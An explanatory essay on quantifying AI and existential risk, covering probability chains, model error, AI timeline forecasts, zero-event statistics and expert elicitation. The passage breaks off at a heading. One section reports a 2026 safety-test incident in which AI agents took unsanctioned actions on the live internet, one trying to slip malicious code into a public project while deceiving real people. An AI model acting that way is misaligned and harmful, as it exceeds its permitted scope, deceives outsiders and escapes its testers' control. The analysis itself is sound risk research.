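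A lower median doesn't mean that AI is safer than the 18.7% suggests. If two unrelated steps each have either a 10% or a 90% chance of happening, and you consider the two values equally likely, your estimate for each step is 50% and the product is 25%. The four equally likely combinations give 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their median is 9%, but their average is still 25%, which is your overall probability that both steps happen.

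*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* demonstrates the same effect with a simulation that anyone can run in a browser. The modellers first took the answers of researchers who had reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy and fitted a distribution to them for each premise. The median risk among the reviewers was 9.15%, but the simulated risk is below 1% half of the time and above 15% a tenth of the time. In a second experiment, the modellers started from Carlsmith's own numbers and gradually widened the distribution around each. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means.

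The drop in the median also depends on how the analyst frames the question. If the model instead lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, widening the distributions lowers the median chance of survival and makes AI look more dangerous, again without any new evidence about AI.

The effect is real for aliens because Sandberg and colleagues ask how often the galaxy is empty, and a simulated galaxy with a million civilisations doesn't change how many of the others are empty. Carlsmith, by contrast, asks how likely a single event is. That probability is an average over all the cases we consider possible, so the few in which the risk is very high count for a lot.

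A forum commenter on the essay *Dissolving AI Risk* used a bet to explain why the average probability matters for decisions. You win $80 or lose $20, and your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Your overall chance is 25%, so the bet is worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20, or $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9%, which would lead you to turn down a good bet. The commenter accepts that the geometric mean can be sensible for pooling several people's forecasts, but not for deciding what to do once you have a distribution.

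The same commenter gives the simple average of Bates's results as 9.65%, about six times the headline figure. But if the program draws each answer independently, the results should average 18.7%, so one of these two figures is probably not a simple average. Mixing different people's answers at random may also lower the average, because it ignores that someone who is pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about others. When Bates asked people directly for the overall risk, their answers averaged 23.2%.

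Bates replied that the distribution itself matters more than the choice of average, and should influence what funders do. This is partly right, because a funder might pay a lot for research that could reveal whether the risk is 1% or 49%. But the commenter points out that one can split any probability in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. The split is useful only if it separates what a funder can change from what they can't. For example, if safety research can make AI systems easier to control, it would be a mistake to treat the difficulty of controlling them as fixed.

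### When the argument itself is wrong

A simulation usually varies only the inputs, so if the formula is wrong, every run is wrong in the same way. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, is the only part of the formula that a risk report provides. Suppose it is one in a billion. You think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so your overall estimate should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the report's calculation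 would barely change this estimate, but checking the argument for mistakes could change it a lot.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. One study of biomedical journals estimated that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts make such mistakes even when lives are at stake. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

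Ord and colleagues wrote their paper during a debate about whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. For a collider at Brookhaven in New York, physicists had put the risk from one kind of exotic matter at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would mean a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. It did have a gap, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, and people can only observe a planet that has survived. Two researchers found and fixed this mistake after the collider had been running for five years, and still concluded that the risk was tiny.

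*The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes another error from the same debate. A team of physicists calculated that the risk was below 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After an outside critic pointed out problems with their analysis, they revised the limit to 1 in 50,000.

The correction matters much less for estimates that are not extreme. Suppose an argument about AI has a 10% chance of being flawed, and you would give the event a 20% chance if it were. Carlsmith's 5% would rise to 6.5% and Soares's 77% would fall to 71%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% for transformative AI by 2043 would rise to 2.4%, about six times as high. Anyone who gives a very low probability therefore needs to be very sure of their model as well as their inputs.

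The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), because it can't be derived from the flawed argument. One solution is to find several independent arguments. For example, a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider included two arguments about the black holes it might make. The first was that they would evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, cosmic rays should have created similar black holes that would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The collider's black holes could be dangerous only if both arguments failed.

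Ord and colleagues admit that their argument might be flawed too. But even if there is only a 10% chance they are right, the one-in-a-billion estimate should rise to about one in ten million.

### A curve that reaches infinity

A recent dispute about AI forecasts shows how much the shape of a model can matter. In 2025, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The group supported it with simulations, including one that estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. They defined this as an AI system that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

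One version of the simulation extends METR's time horizons into the future, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. This horizon starts at 15 minutes and at first doubles every 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to steady doubling and about the same to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, with one choosing six weeks and another ten years.

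titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, worked out what the superexponential curve implies in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

This never exceeds T/0.1, which is 45 months, however large n becomes. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of ten years, counting 2,000 working hours per year.

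| Starting horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, making an AI system's starting time horizon 60 billion times shorter, or 15 nanoseconds, delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. A Reddit user tried the same starting horizon in the full simulation, which also includes steady doubling and assumes that AI speeds up research. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

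The forecasters drew random values for many inputs but kept the 10% fixed. Starting from 15 minutes, the superexponential curve takes 51 months to reach ten years if each doubling is 5% shorter than the one before, and 28 months if it is 15% shorter. The simulation therefore understated the uncertainty in the date.

It is hard to tell from past data which curve is right, because the two curves differ little at first. Five doublings take 22.5 months on the steady curve and 18.4 months on the other. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual rule runs from 5 to 40 hours, a span of three doublings.

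The choice therefore rests mainly on other arguments. The forecasters suggested that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They also noted that horizons had recently grown faster. titotal doubts that the first point carries over to AI, which has far more examples of short tasks to learn from, and thinks the recent speedup may be temporary. These objections are good reasons to doubt the particular curve, but they don't show that growth won't accelerate.

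The model's creators responded that they wanted to be open about the reasoning behind their dates, and that others can criticise and improve even a flawed model. One of them, Eli Lifland, checked the critique for errors before publication and agreed with parts of it. He released an updated model that treats the 10% as uncertain, though titotal thinks most of the objections still apply.

Other readers disagreed about how much the flaws mattered. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique and describes an earlier trial of the simulation with the chance of superexponential growth set to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also welcomes the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit with past data. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, which still has a parameter for how much easier or harder each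 doubling gets.

### The optimizer's curse

Even unbiased estimates become misleading when someone uses them to pick the best of many options. Suppose a funder compares ten projects that would each prevent $100 million of damage. The funder doesn't know this and has only estimates, whose errors are independent with a standard deviation of $30 million. The highest of the ten estimates will be about $146 million on average, so the funder should expect the project with the highest estimate to prevent less damage than estimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

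The problem gets worse as the estimates become more uncertain. Estimates for speculative projects, such as preventing an AI takeover, probably have larger errors, so these projects are more likely to rank first by luck.

The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar projects, moving the least reliable estimates furthest. If the projects' true values vary as much as the errors do, each estimate should move halfway, so with an average of $100 million, an estimate of $160 million becomes $130 million. But the funder may have no reliable average for speculative projects.

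## Estimating the rate of something that has never happened

A funder has no reliable average for projects that prevent AI takeovers, partly because no AI takeover has ever happened. Doctors have a milder version of this problem. If a surgeon has done a new operation 100 times without a death, the observed death rate is zero, but the next patient could still die from it.

### What a clean record rules out

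Suppose each operation has the same chance p of killing the patient. The chance of 100 operations without a death is then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This is 37% if p is 1%, so a clean record is no surprise. If p is 5%, it is only 0.6%, so the record makes a rate of 5% hard to believe. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability, p, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons with more than 30 cases. After 100 operations without a death, the upper bound on the risk of death is about 3%.

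The bound is the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well, so it is too pessimistic to serve as a best estimate. For that, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession. He assumed that before any observations, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without the event, each value gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of a clean record if that value is the true one. The weighted average of p is

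∫p(1 − p)ⁿdp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿdp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

If an event has happened s times in n trials, one estimate of its rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death, this gives 1/102, as if the surgeon had begun with one imaginary death and one imaginary survival. Another common starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, amounts to half an imaginary death and half an imaginary survival.

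| Trials without the event | Jeffreys estimate | Laplace estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but one gives an estimate about twice as high as the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends using what one knows, such as the death rate in similar operations. It also warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations.

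When a side effect turns up only after a drug goes on sale, regulators want companies to estimate its frequency with the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make side effects not observed in trials look more common than they are. A side effect seen in none of 1,000 trial patients would get a frequency of 0.3%, while one seen in a single patient would get 0.1%.

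*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism of upper bounds also compounds when they are multiplied. Suppose an AI company has three independent safeguards, each of which has passed 100 tests without failing. Multiplying the upper bounds on their failure rates gives a 27-in-a-million chance that all three fail together, while multiplying Laplace's estimates gives about one in a million. If the company used upper bounds for this danger and best estimates for another, it could spend its money on the wrong one.

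The absence of recorded harm is also weak evidence of safety if nobody looked properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. A trial that follows patients for a month can't rule out a cancer that takes ten years to appear.

Researchers have worked on AI since 1956, so there have been 70 years without an AI takeover. Laplace's rule gives a 1.4% chance per year, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4%. Neither figure is very informative, because both rules assume the same chance every year, and for most of those years no computer could have taken over anything.

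### Two hundred thousand years of survival

For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, it is much more reasonable to assume a steady risk, and the record is far longer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use that record to put an upper bound on the combined risk from all natural causes, including causes nobody has thought of.

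If the extinction rate is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Fossils from Ethiopia show that modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. The chance of lasting that long is one in a million when μ × 200,000 = 13.8, which makes μ 0.000069, or roughly 1 in 14,000 per year. Higher rates are therefore very hard to believe. The rule of three uses a much looser cut-off of 5%, which would give an upper bound of 1 in 67,000 per year.

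| Length of the record | Starting point | Yearly rate that leaves a 10% chance of surviving this long | Yearly rate that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years | modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years | an older fossil in Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years | the origin of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

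The survivorship objection to the Brookhaven collider argument applies here too. Anyone who studies fossils belongs to a species that lasted long enough to develop science, so perhaps the long record is no evidence of safety.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer with a model in which science can arise in any year. If natural disasters wiped out a species like ours after 1,000 years on average, and science took a million years on average to arise, very few species would develop science. Those few would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find that their species had a short history. Our 200,000-year history is therefore still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate. In this model, survivorship bias weakens the strict bound by a factor of at most 1.2, to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser bound by a factor of less than two.

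The answer fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop and can never come early, because then every scientist would see a long record of human survival, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If extinctions happened once every 10,000 years on average, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). Anyone who accepts that much luck in survival can hardly rule out science coming early by luck. They also note that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. The extinction rates of other mammals provide a check that depends less on our own survival. Even the highest estimate of the typical rate, about 1 in 560,000 per year, is well below the strict bound.

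The bound doesn't limit the risk from new technology, because it covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, but AI agents that can work alone for hours are much newer. On its own, one year without a catastrophe rules out only yearly rates above 95%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the risk of human extinction from technology is much higher than the natural risk. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the strict bound on natural risk. Both Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are guesses.

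The fossil record is somewhat useful for estimating risk when technology makes a natural danger worse. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of wiping out humanity must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times. The same comparison can't be made for an AI takeover, because it has no natural rate.

### When general AI might arrive

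Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, uses Laplace's reasoning to estimate when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956 and has learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and that AGI has not arrived.

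By the end of 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of another failure in 2021 was 65/66. If 2021 was a failure too, the chance of failure in 2022 was 66/67, and so on. Multiplying these chances for the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 gives 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this result because, under the same rule, the founders of the field in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% probability of arriving within a year and a 91% probability of arriving within ten. If they had counted in months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%, though nothing about AI would have been different.

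He therefore replaces the initial 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability", chosen with the help of past inventions and scientific problems. If this is 1/N, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). His central choice of 1/300 falls only to 1/364 after 64 years of failure, because someone who thought from the start that AGI would be hard learns little from its absence so far. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.2%.

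The forecaster also chooses how fast the estimate falls by setting the number of imaginary successes. The formula assumes one, as in Laplace's rule. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), 100 failures reduce a 1/100 chance to 1/200 with one imaginary success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or as a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system. Under the second definition, a tenfold increase in computation is about 231 trials, whether it takes three years or thirty. He expected both quantities to grow quickly, which would put many more trials before 2036.

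| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate is 8%, and he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because there was never a clear-cut "first trial", and the first trial's chance of success would have no bearing on later ones. Davidson agrees that research isn't literally a series of identical trials, but he treats the trials as a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might need. He argues that the results depend mostly on his inputs. When he modelled AGI as a sequence of steps instead, the yearly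 chances differed by less than a factor of two after a few decades.

The method also ignores how close AI is to the goal, a more serious limitation that Davidson acknowledges. If we count 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 in the calendar-year version falls from 4.2% to 2.6%, even though AI improved enormously in those years. Davidson offers his figures as a starting point for people to adjust using such evidence, and by now the adjustment should probably matter far more than the starting point.

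### Which past cases to count

Davidson took his first-trial probability from four reference classes, which are sets of past cases used to estimate a base rate. The last column of the table shows what his formula gives for each class, with calendar years as trials.

| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 1/300 to 1/50 | 4% to 12% |
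| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson has the best data on mathematical conjectures but finds them the least informative, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He considers ambitious technologies the most relevant, but all 11 on his list succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. Failed projects are easier to forget, so he tried to correct for their omission.

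Choosing a base rate for something that has never happened is an example of the reference-class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing about the event itself determines which one to use. If 3% of drivers in a quiet town have an accident each year, but 9% of 22-year-old drivers nationally do, an insurer could justify either figure for a 22-year-old driver in that town. The insurer would do better to look only at 22-year-old drivers in the town, but there may be just forty of them. Narrowing the class makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer to count.

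Choosing a reference class is even harder for political events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency.

People who agree on a model can still reach very different estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that research on modified flu viruses starts a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, but the results differ by a factor of more than ten million.

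People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for a catastrophe caused by AI, though some critics think no class fits. An analyst who uses any of them should make estimates from several and report the spread. If the spread is wide enough to change a funder's decision, the disagreement is about which past cases AI resembles, and more precise calculations won't resolve it.

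### Learning from near misses

Near misses are another source of evidence about a disaster that hasn't happened. At a true rate of 0.4% a year, a century of records has a 67% chance of containing no disaster, but it may contain many near misses. They also avoid part of the survivorship problem, because people survive to record them. Beard and colleagues cite the risk analyst Gordon Woo, who argues that risk models should include near misses.

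Nuclear engineers call such events accident precursors, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a programme to analyse them. Suppose a backup pump fails during a power cut, but a second pump keeps the reactor cool. Analysts take a model of the plant, set the power supply and the first pump to "failed", and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. They then calculate how likely the reactor core was to be damaged from that point on.

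Precursors can add a lot of information. If a country has 1,000 reactor-years of operation and no core damage, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. If its records also contain 20 precursors that each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in core damage, and two that each had a 1-in-100 chance, the expected number of accidents is 0.04, or 1 in 25,000 per reactor-year. This estimate is only as good as the plant model, but engineers can test pumps and valves separately.

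Without such a model, one could assume a fixed ratio of near misses to disasters, but nobody has even a rough one for AI. In the last century, the safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that every major injury at work came with 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. People came to call this a law, but *Quality indicators for ICU* points out that it was only an estimate.

### Ten test runs out of 122

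In 2026, AI developers and testers began to report events that look like precursors. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported incidents in which agents trying to solve a challenge also went beyond their tests, according to CyberScoop. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the companies were showing off their models' power. AISI has less reason to do that, and it also published the number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate.

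AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived real people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

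Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs are independent, the standard error is √(0.082 × 0.918 ÷ 122), or about 2.5 percentage points. Going 1.645 standard errors either way gives a 90% interval of 4% to 12%. The Wilson interval, a common correction for small counts, is about 5% to 13%.

The models included in this average differed widely. AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5 and none for the other five models.

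| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 13% to 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1% to 12% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | upper bound of 7%, by the rule of three |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5% to 13% |

The 8% therefore depends on how often AISI ran each model. If it had used Mythos 5 every time, the rate would probably have been closer to 21%. All the intervals are also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

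The rate also can't be applied to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, a combination that isn't available to the public. Nobody had told the agents not to involve outsiders. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so the 8% can't be treated as a rate of knowing deception.

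This rate also measures attempts rather than harm. Estimating harm as a nuclear engineer would requires the probability that an attempt like this gets past everyone who could stop it. If reviewers miss one attempt in ten, 0.8% of such runs would succeed, and if they miss one in a hundred, 0.08% would. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, but it has no equivalent of the plant model from which to calculate that margin. A successful attempt would still be many steps away from a lasting loss of human control, and a count of test runs provides no evidence about most of those steps.

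The incident shows that a clean record can mislead when the system being tested keeps changing. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as the models improved. The rule of three could not have given it an upper bound on the rate for Mythos 5, however many uneventful runs it had with the earlier models.

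AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, which could change the earlier record. It is also restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. If the next 122 runs pass without an incident, the rule of three will give an upper bound of about 2.5% on the incident rate for those models under the new controls, but nobody could tell from that result whether the models had become safer or the controls had stopped them.

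## What expert panels and forecasting tournaments have found

Researchers usually estimate the chances of the later steps towards a catastrophe by asking many people and combining their answers. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that quantified existential hazards and found that 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source that discussed AI.

### Averaging and its limits

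Averaging experts' forecasts helps because their individual errors partly cancel, but it can't remove an error they all share. Suppose each expert's guess at the year some AI system will arrive has a typical individual error of 20 years, and the whole field is off by a further 10 years because everyone has read the same papers. One expert's typical error is then √(20² + 10²), or about 22 years. Averaging 16 experts cuts the individual part to 20/√16, or 5 years, and the total to about 11 years. Averaging a thousand experts would still leave an error of about 10 years.

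The choice of average matters when opinions differ a lot. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the mean is 5.9%, the median is 1%, and the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to 1.6%. Most surveys on existential risk report the median, which in this example would still be 1% if the tenth expert had said 2%.

Medians also don't combine the way one person's probabilities do, as Beard and colleagues warn. In this invented example, three experts each estimate the probabilities of two steps.

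| Expert | People build superintelligent AI | It then kills everyone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| C | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 9% |

Multiplying the medians for the two steps gives 5%, but the experts' median overall estimate is 9%. A model like Carlsmith's built from survey medians can therefore give a result that doesn't match the panel's overall estimate.

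### Panels that talk first

In the 1950s, the American research organisation RAND developed the Delphi technique, in which experts answer the same questions in two or more rounds. After each round, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Experts with extreme answers have to justify them, and everyone can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for the panel to defer to its most famous member.

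Delphi panels usually aim for consensus, which can lead people to give up a well-founded minority view. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which some analysts now use in models of AI misuse, does not seek consensus. Participants argue about their estimates directly, then submit final ones anonymously, and the organiser averages them. However, discussion may lead people to identify with opposing camps and move towards the extremes.

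Experts' answers also depend on how the interviewer questions them. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim challenged them to name a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Afterwards, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be enough. This kind of questioning gets reasons from people who would otherwise refuse to answer, but it could also lead them to take a far-fetched idea too seriously.

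Another approach is to give some experts more weight than others. In Roger Cooke's "classical" method, the weights depend on how well each expert does on test questions whose answers the analyst knows or can soon find out. Suppose one expert puts a risk at 2% and another at 10%, and their test results give them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The pooled estimate is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10%, or 4%, compared with 6% for a plain average.

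Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions, has outperformed simple averages of expert estimates in several studies. But for existential risk, nobody knows which test questions are relevant. One alternative is to give more weight to experts whose answers stay the same over time. In a study of sea-level rise, researchers asked experts for the same estimate twice, two years apart, without letting them look up their first answers. But this approach would give less weight to experts who rightly changed their estimates because they had learned something in those two years.

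Beard and colleagues rated ten methods informally on four criteria. The table shows eight of them.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | low to medium | very low | high | low |
| Averaged survey | medium | low | medium | low |
| Weighted average | low to medium | low | low | low |
| Delphi, IDEA and similar | medium to high | medium | low | medium |
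| Prediction market | medium | low | medium | low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | low | low | high | low |
| Bayesian network (a map of causes with a probability for each link) | medium to high | high | low | medium |
| Large scientific model, adapted | high | high | very low | high |

Every method scores low on at least one criterion. Adapted scientific models, such as those climate researchers use, score best, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI affects the world. For AI, Beard and colleagues recommend replacing unstructured surveys with a method like Delphi.

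Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that better analyses will require large investments and that rigorous methods are harder to use. That is true of Bayesian networks, but some of the improvements Beard and colleagues want require little investment. Calibration training, for example, takes a few hours, and few of the people who had published estimates reported having any.

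### Paying forecasters to predict each other

A tournament organiser can't pay people for an accurate forecast about 2100, because nobody will know the answer in time. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying them for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers instead. The organiser splits people with strong track records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close her forecast is to the other team's median, which the organiser knows as soon as everyone has answered.

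Forecasters rewarded for matching each other's answers may all agree on a lazy one. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once all three give it, because nobody can gain by changing theirs alone.

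The careful answer is the only one that remains stable if two assumptions hold. First, everyone knows that at least one of them, say Anna, will do the work whatever the others do. Second, everyone expects people who do the work to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie then have to do the work too, because that is the only way to match Anna.

The second assumption is the harder one to meet for AI. In a more general version of the model, the forecaster cares about the truth with strength α and about the prize with strength π. If the truth is θ and the average of the other forecasts is m, she chooses her forecast f to minimise the expected value of

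α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of m) / (α + π)

If she thinks the others are unbiased, her estimates of θ and m are the same, so she reports what she believes. But suppose she believes the risk from AI is 10% and expects the others to say 1%. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth, she should report (10% + 3 × 1%)/4, or 3.25%. A larger prize would move her answer further from her belief.

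Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting only people with good track records, so that each team has a reason to trust the other's judgement. They also suggest using large teams, which reduces the temptation to ignore information that the other side may not have. If each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Their third suggestion is to keep team membership anonymous, which makes collusion harder.

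Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One randomly chosen group could win money for accuracy, another could win money for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a prize draw. They scored everyone relative to the control group's average error, so lower scores are better.

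| Group | People | Median error, best guesses | Median error, full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Paying people to match the panel worked as well as paying them for accuracy when they gave best guesses, and slightly less well when they gave full ranges. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder, but all the questions closed within four weeks. Someone predicting a superforecaster's estimate of next month's oil price can start from today's price, but has no similar starting point for the risk of extinction.

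A second study shows that two independent teams of skilled forecasters can agree with each other and still share a large error. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change the number. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their pooled median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. About 379,000 people actually died in 2020, and 317,000 died in 2021 by late September. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were small on average.

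Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a silver standard that should be treated with caution, and acknowledge that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the time horizon lengthens, but have not yet been able to test this.

### The 2022 tournament

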